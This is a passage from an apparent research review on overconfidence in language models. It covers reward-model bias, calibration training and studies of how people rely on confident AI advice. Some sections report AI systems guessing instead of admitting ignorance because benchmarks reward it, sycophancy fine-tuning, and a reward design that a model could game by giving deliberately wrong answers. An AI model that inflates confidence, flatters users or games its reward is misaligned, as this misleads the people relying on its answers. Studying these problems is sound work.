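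In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence regardless of a response's quality. They added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each response in pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even for responses that raters had rejected. When the better response had the low score and the worse response had the high one, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

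Models trained on such rewards state higher confidence. Leng and colleagues asked two models common-sense questions before and after human-feedback training, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before training, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards. In their main experiments, standard human-feedback training generally raised accuracy but made stated confidence less well calibrated.

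It is less clear where the reward models' bias comes from. Their training data seldom includes explicit confidence scores, so they probably did not learn it from raters who chose "9 out of 10" over "2 out of 10". Raters may have preferred confident prose, and the reward models may have extended that preference to numbers, but the experiment did not test this.

### Conflicting results on stated confidence

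Instruction tuning doesn't always worsen the calibration of the confidence a model states in words or numbers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that it improved the calibration of stated confidence but worsened that of internal confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it made stated confidence worse too. In their six models, the average calibration error for stated percentages rose from 0.39 in the base versions to 0.61 in the tuned versions in chat format.

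The two studies measured confidence in different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a model's confidence in each of the four options, while Terranova and colleagues asked only about the answer the model gave. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time and states 90% confidence in any option it is asked about. Its calibration error is 0.65 over all four options, because only a quarter of them are right, but 0.20 over its own answers. People who ask for advice normally see only the model's chosen answer, so the test by Terranova and colleagues, which found an improvement, is closer to their situation.

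The improvement is also compatible with the harm that Leng and colleagues found, because they compared models after human-feedback training with instruction-tuned models rather than base models. Instruction tuning may teach a model to state its confidence in a usable form, and human-feedback training may then inflate that confidence. This explanation is still untested, because neither study measured stated confidence in one model after every training stage.

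### Why guessing pays

Benchmarks give developers another reason to produce models that answer when they should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth could give partial credit. On a typical benchmark, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

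Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one admits when it doesn't know and the other always guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores 70 on average. The second ranks higher, although it gives an average of 30 wrong answers and the first gives none.

Under the paper's proposed penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, the expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* exceeds the threshold *t*:

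$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \iff p(1-t) > (1-p)t \iff p > t$$

This is the traveller's rule again: a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, although the paper misprints it as 2. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The model that always guesses would gain 10 points from its lucky guesses and lose 90 from its wrong ones, which would bring its total to −20, while the cautious model would still score 60.

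The paper recommends building this penalty into the main benchmarks. It argues that adding another test for made-up answers would do little while those benchmarks reward guessing.

Scoring is a better explanation for why models guess than for why they sound sure. On a test that checks only the answer, a model would neither lose nor gain points by adding "I'm about 30% sure" to a guess, so the test doesn't reward accurate confidence. Developers can reduce guessing without waiting for benchmarks to change, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.

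### Confidence in a model's own answers

Tuned models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a multiple-choice question with one of its four options already given as the answer. In one version, the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, and in the other, in the user's message. They measured the model's confidence in that answer in three ways.

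| Measure of confidence | Average increase, six open models | Increase, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Choice of words, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. But they supplied every option in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so telling the model that an answer was its own was enough to raise its confidence. The same effect may have inflated the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues measured on HaluEval, where they told models that ready-made answers were their own.

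People can use this finding by copying a question and its answer into a new conversation and asking how likely the answer is to be right. In the experiment, presenting answers as the user's reduced calibration error on MMLU by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. The models were still too confident. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should total 100%. It totaled 135% to 243% for answers presented as the user's, and 198% to 315% for answers presented as the model's.

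### Training a model to agree with users

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, could harm calibration if the model's confidence came to depend on the user's beliefs instead of the evidence. The finding that models trust their own answers more than a user's seems to contradict this, but that experiment did not involve training models to please anyone.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports an experiment that gave Qwen3-8B one point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and took one away for contradicting it. The model could earn up to half a point more for words that expressed certainty. After 750 training steps, its calibration error on 1,000 MMLU questions had risen from 0.097 to 0.103. That increase could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38), so the experiment did not show the collapse described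 in the title.

The result doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless to calibration either. The training may have been too weak, since the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts before training began. Sahoo also measured only the model's internal confidence, using the probabilities it assigned to the four options. The training rewarded words that expressed certainty, and the model may have learned to use more of them while its internal probabilities hardly changed. That change in wording would matter most to people reading its answers.

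### Training that rewards calibration

Developers can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the usual reward for problems with checkable answers, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted a Brier-type penalty:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

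$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The reward needs both parts, because with the Brier penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Even with both parts, a deliberately wrong answer could score better than an honest one if the penalty were the logarithmic loss used in pretraining. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would then earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn zero.

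Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often lacked evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions it had not trained on.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
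| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's stated confidence predicted which HotpotQA answers were correct no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). Its results match those of a model that states nearly 100% confidence every time. Adding the Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

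The base model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated, even though base models' internal confidence is often well calibrated. On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong reward lowered the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more answers right. The error rose only on the unfamiliar tasks, where the model's accuracy barely changed.

The repaired model's confidence scores matched its average accuracy better than they separated right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21. If it had given its average accuracy, 62.1%, as its confidence on every question, it would have scored about 0.235 with no calibration error. Its AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well.

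The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks, where the calibration error was 0.21. That is less than half the 0.46 from ordinary training, but still large. If all of it were overconfidence, the model would state about 77% confidence on average and be right 56% of the time. A person whose threshold for relying on advice fell between those two figures would follow advice that they should check.

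Training on mathematics gave a similar result. The Brier penalty lowered calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% instead of 72.9%. On other subjects, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy also fell, from 52.5% to 50.9%. In a variant, the model first learned from written examples of how to analyse its uncertainty. Its calibration error on other subjects was lower still, at 0.18, but its accuracy there was only 43.8%.

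*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this approach. It keeps a reward that combines correctness with a Brier penalty, but also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning, before it reaches an answer.

Other methods avoid the need for known answers. Leng and colleagues corrected the reward in human-feedback training instead. In one version, they removed the stated confidence *s* from a response, had the reward model score what was left, and compared this score *r* with a running average *r̄*. The final reward was

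$$r + 2(r - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

A response given with 90% confidence gains an extra 0.8 if it scores one point above average and loses 0.8 if it scores one point below. Another version retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. On grade-school mathematics problems, this lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error by 6.4 percentage points compared with standard training and raised its accuracy by 2.7. But both versions rely on the reward model to identify good responses, so a persuasive wrong answer could still earn a bonus for high confidence.

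Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training, without changing the model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses the better-calibrated confidence of a base model to correct that of a tuned one. Using Google's Gemma-3-12B as the base model reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. The two models don't have to come from the same developer, but the base model's own calibration limits how well the method can work.

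### Why a developer might not adopt it

Developers who rank models by accuracy have little reason to give up even one point of accuracy for better calibration. Most of the benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined would show the drop in accuracy but not the gain in calibration, and developers seldom publish calibration results. They may also worry that customers will prefer a rival model that sounds more certain.

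Calibrated answers can cost more to produce because they can be longer. In the HotpotQA experiment, the average output grew from 92 tokens to 249, mostly because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without that analysis, the output was 113 tokens, but the calibration error was 0.09 instead of 0.03. A company that answers millions of questions a day might accept the larger error to save money.

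Damani and colleagues tested the Brier penalty on a model with seven billion parameters, and a large commercial model might respond differently. The method also needs questions with known answers, which are plentiful in mathematics but scarce for advice about a career or a relationship. Calibration carried over only partly between factual tasks, so a developer can't assume that training on mathematics will correct overconfidence in advice on tenancy law.

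*DiCal* (2026), which presents another method for correcting confidence after training, warns that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong. Even when a model's 90% confidence is accurate, one in ten of the answers it gives with that confidence will be wrong, and people may stop checking those answers. Not checking is the right decision for someone who needs less than 90% confidence to rely on an answer. It is a problem when people treat 90% as certainty, or when a developer advertises a model as calibrated after testing it on only a few kinds of question.

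A developer who accepted all these drawbacks would still solve only part of the problem. The Brier penalty applies to a confidence estimate that the model states when prompted, and ordinary chatbot answers don't include one. A model could learn to accurately report 60% confidence when asked and still write its usual answers in the same confident tone. To change what people normally see, the developer would have to display the estimate or train the wording to match it.

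## How people read an answer's confidence and act on it

Chatbots seldom give a numerical probability that their answers are correct, so people judge how sure a model is from its wording, fluency and the length of its answer. The argument's second premise is that people take this apparent confidence at face value and act on it. This would be false if people discounted the confident tone and judged the answer realistically, or if they believed the answer but didn't act on it.

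### From text to belief

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in their answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. For multiple choice, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". They chose questions from across the range of internal confidence, which made the sets harder than usual, and the models got between 50% and 63% right.

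The participants were 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 of them read the models' default explanations.

| Model | Calibration error (ECE): model | Calibration error: readers | Discrimination (AUROC): model | Discrimination: readers |
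|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues express the calibration gap as the difference between readers' calibration error and the model's. The gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mainly because readers thought the models were right more often than they were. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o because the two errors were similar in size, but the model's internal confidence was somewhat too low on the trivia questions, while readers' confidence was often too high.

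The second gap, in discrimination, was large for all three models. Readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, and much worse than the models' internal confidence did. This gap is more harmful than the first because readers who lowered all their estimates would still not know which answers to doubt.

People who thought they knew a subject were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among those who read GPT-3.5's answers, participants who expected to get more than half of a topic's questions right had an AUROC of 0.600, and the rest had 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But few participants had real expertise. A tax lawyer reading an answer about tax law might catch mistakes that these participants missed. The models are also several generations old, so the gaps may be different for current ones.

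### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations in one of nine styles. The model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words, the median short one had 34, and the statement of confidence alone had about nine.

Readers were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

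The length of a model's explanation is a poor guide to what it knows, because a model can write a long justification for any answer. Length can be a fair clue with people, since someone who is guessing may soon run out of things to say. In this experiment, the researchers asked the models for reasons at a set length, whether or not the answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording followed its internal confidence, using only the responses from participants who happened to have read the matching wording. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" when internal confidence was 65% or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. Readers' calibration error fell from 0.264 to 0.150 for GPT-3.5, from 0.291 to 0.225 for PaLM 2, and from 0.165 to 0.111 for GPT-4o. Their AUROC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, which closed about two-thirds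 of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2.

These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same responses. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUROC was 0.649, both still better than with the default explanations. On the other hand, nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently matched its internal confidence. People who did might come to give its hedges more weight.

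Better judgement of the answers did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the model's wording to its internal confidence did not make participants more accurate, because they had no better answer to replace the ones they doubted. Outside the study, people can sometimes check another source, as when a traveller who doubts a model's visa advice calls the consulate.

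### What a hedge means to different readers

Steyvers and colleagues used three fixed levels of confidence, but models hedge in many more ways, and readers disagree about what each one means. Terranova and colleagues recruited ten native speakers of each of seven languages: English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. They showed each group 80 answers that GPT-5 mini had worded with varying certainty. For each answer, participants estimated the lowest and highest chance of being right that the wording seemed to imply.

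Readers gave wide ranges, averaging 39% to 61% in English, and the average width varied from 22 points in Italian to 29 in Hindi. A range that wide is good enough for some decisions. If "I'm fairly sure" could mean anything from 65% to 90%, someone settling a pub quiz argument can accept the answer, but the traveller, who needs at least 90%, should probably check it.

Italian and Hindi speakers read the weakest phrases as more confident than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers read the strongest phrases as less confident than everyone else did. Differences in the phrases, rather than the readers, may explain some of this, because GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set in each language and its Italian hedges may have expressed more confidence.

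Readers of the same language disagreed too. For 25% of the Japanese phrases and 14% of the English ones, their ranges split into two groups that did not overlap. In English, a single unusual reader usually caused the split. Terranova and colleagues had already excluded six of the 70 annotators for reading very strong phrases as weak or very weak ones as strong. This is a sensible check for carelessness, but it may also have removed people who really do read hedges that way.

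The same study compared how well different signals of confidence matched accuracy in 23 open models. On multiple-choice questions, the best calibrated signal was the probability a model gave to each option, which chatbot users never see. Next came how often a model's repeated answers agreed, followed by hedges such as "probably", which the researchers converted into probabilities using the readers' ranges. Stated percentages, such as "85%", were the worst calibrated.

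That ranking does not carry over to open questions, which are closer to what people ask chatbots. When several of the models answered without a list of options, the calibration error was 0.490 for hedges and 0.537 for word probabilities. The probability of a freely written answer depends partly on how natural the phrasing is, so it measures correctness less directly. Both errors are so large that neither signal would be much use without correction.

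### Whether people rely on what they read

A person can notice a hedge and still follow the advice, so reliance has to be measured directly. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured it in people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair. Participants saw 60 difficult geography questions, half in each language. For each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. The researchers also studied models' wording in Mandarin, but left it out of this experiment because the models produced too few weak hedges in that language.

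| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded replies that people relied on | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Product of the two | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

The same people relied more on answers in Japanese than in English, whether the answers expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty. Rathi and colleagues attribute this to the Japanese custom of hedging, which models imitate. Readers who expect frequent hedges have little reason to treat one as a warning. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to express its certainty, 59% of its Japanese answers contained a weak phrase, compared with about 4% of its English ones.

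Terranova and colleagues asked readers how sure the model seemed, and found that Japanese readers saw less confidence in strong phrases than others did. Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would use the answer, which may explain why the two studies' findings seem to conflict. People may see less certainty in an answer and still rely on it more, so a study of how people interpret hedges can't predict on its own what they will do.

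Participants relied most on plain replies, such as "The answer is...", which neither hedge nor claim certainty. Most chatbot answers take this form. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier study of people in the United States, likewise found that they relied heavily on answers whether the confidence was explicit or only implied. It also found that people who rate text for models are biased against expressions of uncertainty, which may help explain why reward models favour high confidence.

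Rathi and colleagues call the product in the last row "overreliance risk", the probability that a person relies on a strongly worded answer that is wrong. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from MMLU questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. Multiplying them also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. Participants could hardly do otherwise, because they never saw the answers.

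A high rate of reliance isn't necessarily a mistake either. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time. By the threshold rule, following them is sensible unless a mistake does more than about eight times as much harm as a right answer does good. Little is at stake in a geography question, so the participants who looked up a third of the strongly worded English replies may have been too cautious.

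### Confident advice and hesitant advice

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues varied an AI's stated confidence separately from whether it was right. They gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw an answer they believed came from an AI, with a note that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their own answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles. The stated confidence matched the advice's accuracy on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and was moderate on the other five.

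Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the advice's stated confidence matched its accuracy, but by two points when the confidence was reversed. Anyone who followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice would gain only in the first case, so the difference shows how strongly the confidence labels influenced participants.

The study measured over-reliance and under-reliance with odds ratios. For over-reliance, it looked at participants who started with the right answer and received wrong advice, and divided the number who gave up their answer by the number who kept it. For under-reliance, it looked at participants who started with a wrong answer and received right advice, and divided the number who rejected the advice by the number who accepted it. A ratio above 1 means the error was more common than the correct choice.

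| AI's stated confidence | Over-reliance: giving up a right answer | Under-reliance: rejecting right advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 |

When the advice was wrong, high confidence made people much more likely to abandon a right answer, though most still kept it. Low confidence had a larger effect in the other direction, since people who were wrong usually stayed wrong when the right advice was hesitant. Participants also rated confident advice as more useful, so developers may be right to worry that customers prefer a model that sounds certain.

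The design makes the exact figures uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same label on each, so some of the difference between labels may come from the puzzles themselves. Rejection may also be more common in this experiment than in ordinary use, because people who have just committed to an answer may defend it, whereas people who ask a chatbot often have no answer yet.

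Participants had no way to know that the labels were misleading on seven of the puzzles. Believing the labels was reasonable, and it led participants astray only because the confidence was wrong. Fregosi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for the second premise, and they also find that people take doubt at face value as well as certainty.

### When an answer is always on offer

Sometimes the best response to a question is "I don't know". Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI advice makes people less willing to give that response. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom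 write about online, and the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the second, which used recorded wrong answers so that the tool always responded, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. The table gives the results of the fourth experiment, which reminded those participants of the payment at every question. Its last column is the remainder after the first two.

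| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People with AI guessed at questions they would otherwise have declined to answer, and they also got fewer questions right. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, people who were not paid for accuracy got 27.5% right without AI and 9.2% with it. Some of them must have given the AI's wrong answer in place of a right one they already had or would have reached.

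Payment helped a little. People consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and got more right, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on willingness to decline, but did not find this in any of the three experiments. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results. Without payment, people who saw the advice answered "I don't know" only 1% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw no advice.

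In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 30 and accuracy was 28%. With AI, confidence was 76 and accuracy was 10%. The comparison is approximate because the scale was not explicitly described as a probability and participants also gave a rating when they declined to answer. Even so, they seem to have had a fair idea of how little they knew until the AI gave them an answer.

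With ten cents to gain or lose, it makes sense to answer when the chance of being right is above 50%. Paid participants with AI had an average confidence rating of 74, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. They applied the decision rule well enough, but they were far too confident.

### What rigged advice can show

The researchers deliberately made the advice almost always wrong because, when an AI is usually right, an experiment can't easily distinguish sensible trust from blind trust. With wrong advice, any drop in "I don't know" responses must come from something other than the quality of the AI's answers. The experiments show that people often don't detect wrong advice on questions they can't answer themselves, and that just having an answer available makes most of them stop saying "I don't know".

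Participants were right 27.5% of the time on their own, and following rigged AI advice cut their accuracy to 9%. This result can't show that AI makes people less accurate in ordinary use, where the advice isn't rigged. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest of the six questions but were often right on the others. Copying an AI's advice would have raised participants' accuracy if the AI was right more than 27.5% of the time.

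The participants were not necessarily foolish to trust these answers. Most people find that chatbots usually get simple facts right, and participants never learned that the answers were wrong. People will at first trust a new source that resembles a reliable one. It would be more worrying if they kept trusting it after they had reason not to.

The experiments also don't show how much the AI's tone mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had advice with people who had none, and did not vary how confident the advice sounded. A wrong answer that began "I'm not sure, but" might have left more people willing to say "I don't know". Terranova and colleagues found that readers broadly understand such hedges, so hedging would probably have some effect, but measuring its size would require experiments that add hedges on purpose.

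### Confidence in oneself

Whether people seek an AI's advice depends on how they rate themselves as well as the AI. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 Americans to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's. They could then request a plan written by GPT-4, and did so for 81% of the events.

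People were more likely to ask for the AI's advice if they had more confidence in it, and less likely to if they had more confidence in themselves. A difference of one standard deviation in either rating changed the odds of asking by a factor of about five. People who were surer of themselves also copied less of the advice when they asked for it. Copying was common, and just over half of the plans written with advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's text, compared with 5% of the plans written without it.

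The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan to see whether people would notice. People who asked for advice included the missing step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who declined. The first study couldn't show that the advice caused this difference, because people who ask for help may be worse planners. In a second study with 300 people, the researchers therefore assigned the advice at random and removed more steps. People with advice included 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people without it.

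The advice was still useful overall. In the second study, plans written with it covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for plans written without it. GPT-4 scored the plans, however, and may have favoured those that resembled its own. People who relied on the advice wrote fuller plans that still had the AI's omissions, which may be a worthwhile trade-off for a dinner party.

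Being randomly assigned to receive advice also raised people's confidence in the AI afterwards, though they had learned nothing about whether its plan was any good. The evidence is thin for Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that advice raised people's confidence in themselves too. People of average initial self-confidence ended with the same self-confidence whether or not they had received advice. The conclusion rests on a small difference in how closely self-confidence ratings before and after the task were related (*p* = 0.042), and that difference did not carry over to the next event people planned.

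### Good advice that people turn down

Most of the experiments that found heavy reliance gave people questions they could not answer. Rathi and colleagues chose hard geography questions, Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions from unfamiliar subjects, and Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details that few viewers would remember. People have low self-confidence on such questions, and people with low self-confidence take more advice. The results therefore apply less to people who ask for advice in their own field, where they may be too slow to accept it.

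The participants who rejected correct but hesitant advice on logic puzzles made a kind of mistake that older research gives some reason to expect. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people normally give too little weight to others' advice, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion when going halfway would be more accurate. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people who trusted their own knowledge were reluctant to use AI advice even when the system was demonstrably reliable.

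Under-reliance is easy to overlook because it leaves no obvious trace. Suppose the model is 98% likely to be right that the traveller needs no visa, but its stated confidence is only 70%. At 70%, following the advice would have an expected loss of €200, so she calls the consulate. Calling is worth €32 less on average than following the advice, but she has no reason to suspect that the stated confidence was too low. In the original example, she skipped the call because the model was overconfident, which cost her €112.

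Overconfidence is the worse error for her because a mistake would do serious harm and checking takes little effort. The tradeoff was different on the logic puzzles, where participants couldn't check the advice and accepting a wrong answer was no worse than missing a right one. People in a pilot study solved about 26% of the puzzles on their own. A participant who accepted every piece of advice, however unsure the AI claimed to be, would have scored 50%.

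## Why users cannot check a model's true confidence

To work out how far to discount a model's stated confidence, people would need to know either how often the model is right when it states that level of confidence on that kind of question, or how confident it is internally in its answer. The third premise is that they can learn neither. But people can try several checks, and some reveal more than this premise implies.

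### Noticing from experience

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang et al., 2024) tested whether people notice, from using an AI, that it sounds too sure. In the first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw an AI's answer with a percentage confidence, and could then change their own. The "AI" was a script that was right 70% of the time for everyone. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest, with individual photos up to 15 points above or below the average.

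After ten practice photos, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI answered correctly, less than the 33% expected from random guessing. Most participants in both groups thought the AI's confidence was about right.

The participants could hardly have done better, because nobody told them which answers were correct. Even if they had known, ten photos would have been too few to judge the AI's confidence. An AI that is 80% accurate gets seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time, so seven right answers at 80% confidence would have given them little reason for suspicion.

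In the second experiment, another 126 people got help during the practice stage. A notice told them which kind of AI they had, and they had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box confirming they understood it. They learned after each practice photo whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. In both experiments, participants then judged 30 more photos without feedback. The table gives the results for those 30 photos. The gain is the rise in accuracy from people's first answers to their final ones.

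| AI's average confidence | Help in practice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

The differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves. Under-reliance looks very high even with the calibrated AI because Li and colleagues counted every photo on which a participant did not switch to the AI's right answer. That count seems to include photos where the participant had already chosen the right answer. The over-reliance rate can't be a share of all 30 photos, since the AI was wrong on only nine of them.

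Without help, overconfidence raised over-reliance from 28% to 41%, and people's accuracy improved by about five points less than with the calibrated AI. Underconfidence reduced that gain slightly more, because people rejected right answers.

With the help of a notice that gave them the answer, 74% of participants recognised overconfidence and 76% recognised underconfidence, so about a quarter still got it wrong. Over-reliance on the overconfident AI fell to 32%, but under-reliance rose to 80%, and the gain in accuracy did not differ significantly from the gain without help. People had become warier of the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. On a seven-point scale, their trust in its predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 among people who got no help, although its answers were equally accurate for both groups.

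Li and colleagues suggest that people find an overconfident AI arrogant, as they would an overconfident coworker. The notice may also have contributed, because its example described an AI with 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was ten. Anyone who took the example as a guide would have corrected too much. The experiment is therefore good evidence that knowing the direction of the error isn't enough to fix it, but it doesn't show whether people could use an exact correction, such as treating this AI's stated confidence of 80% as 70%.

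### How many answers a person would have to check

A more patient user could keep a record. Suppose someone notes every answer that a model gives with 90% confidence, finds out whether each was right, and wants to know whether the true rate is only 80%. The approximate number of answers needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

where *p*₀ is the claimed accuracy and *p*₁ the true one. The constant 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly calling a calibrated model overconfident to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching a model that is overconfident by the stated amount. For 90% and 80%, the formula gives

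$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.3 + 0.842 \times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

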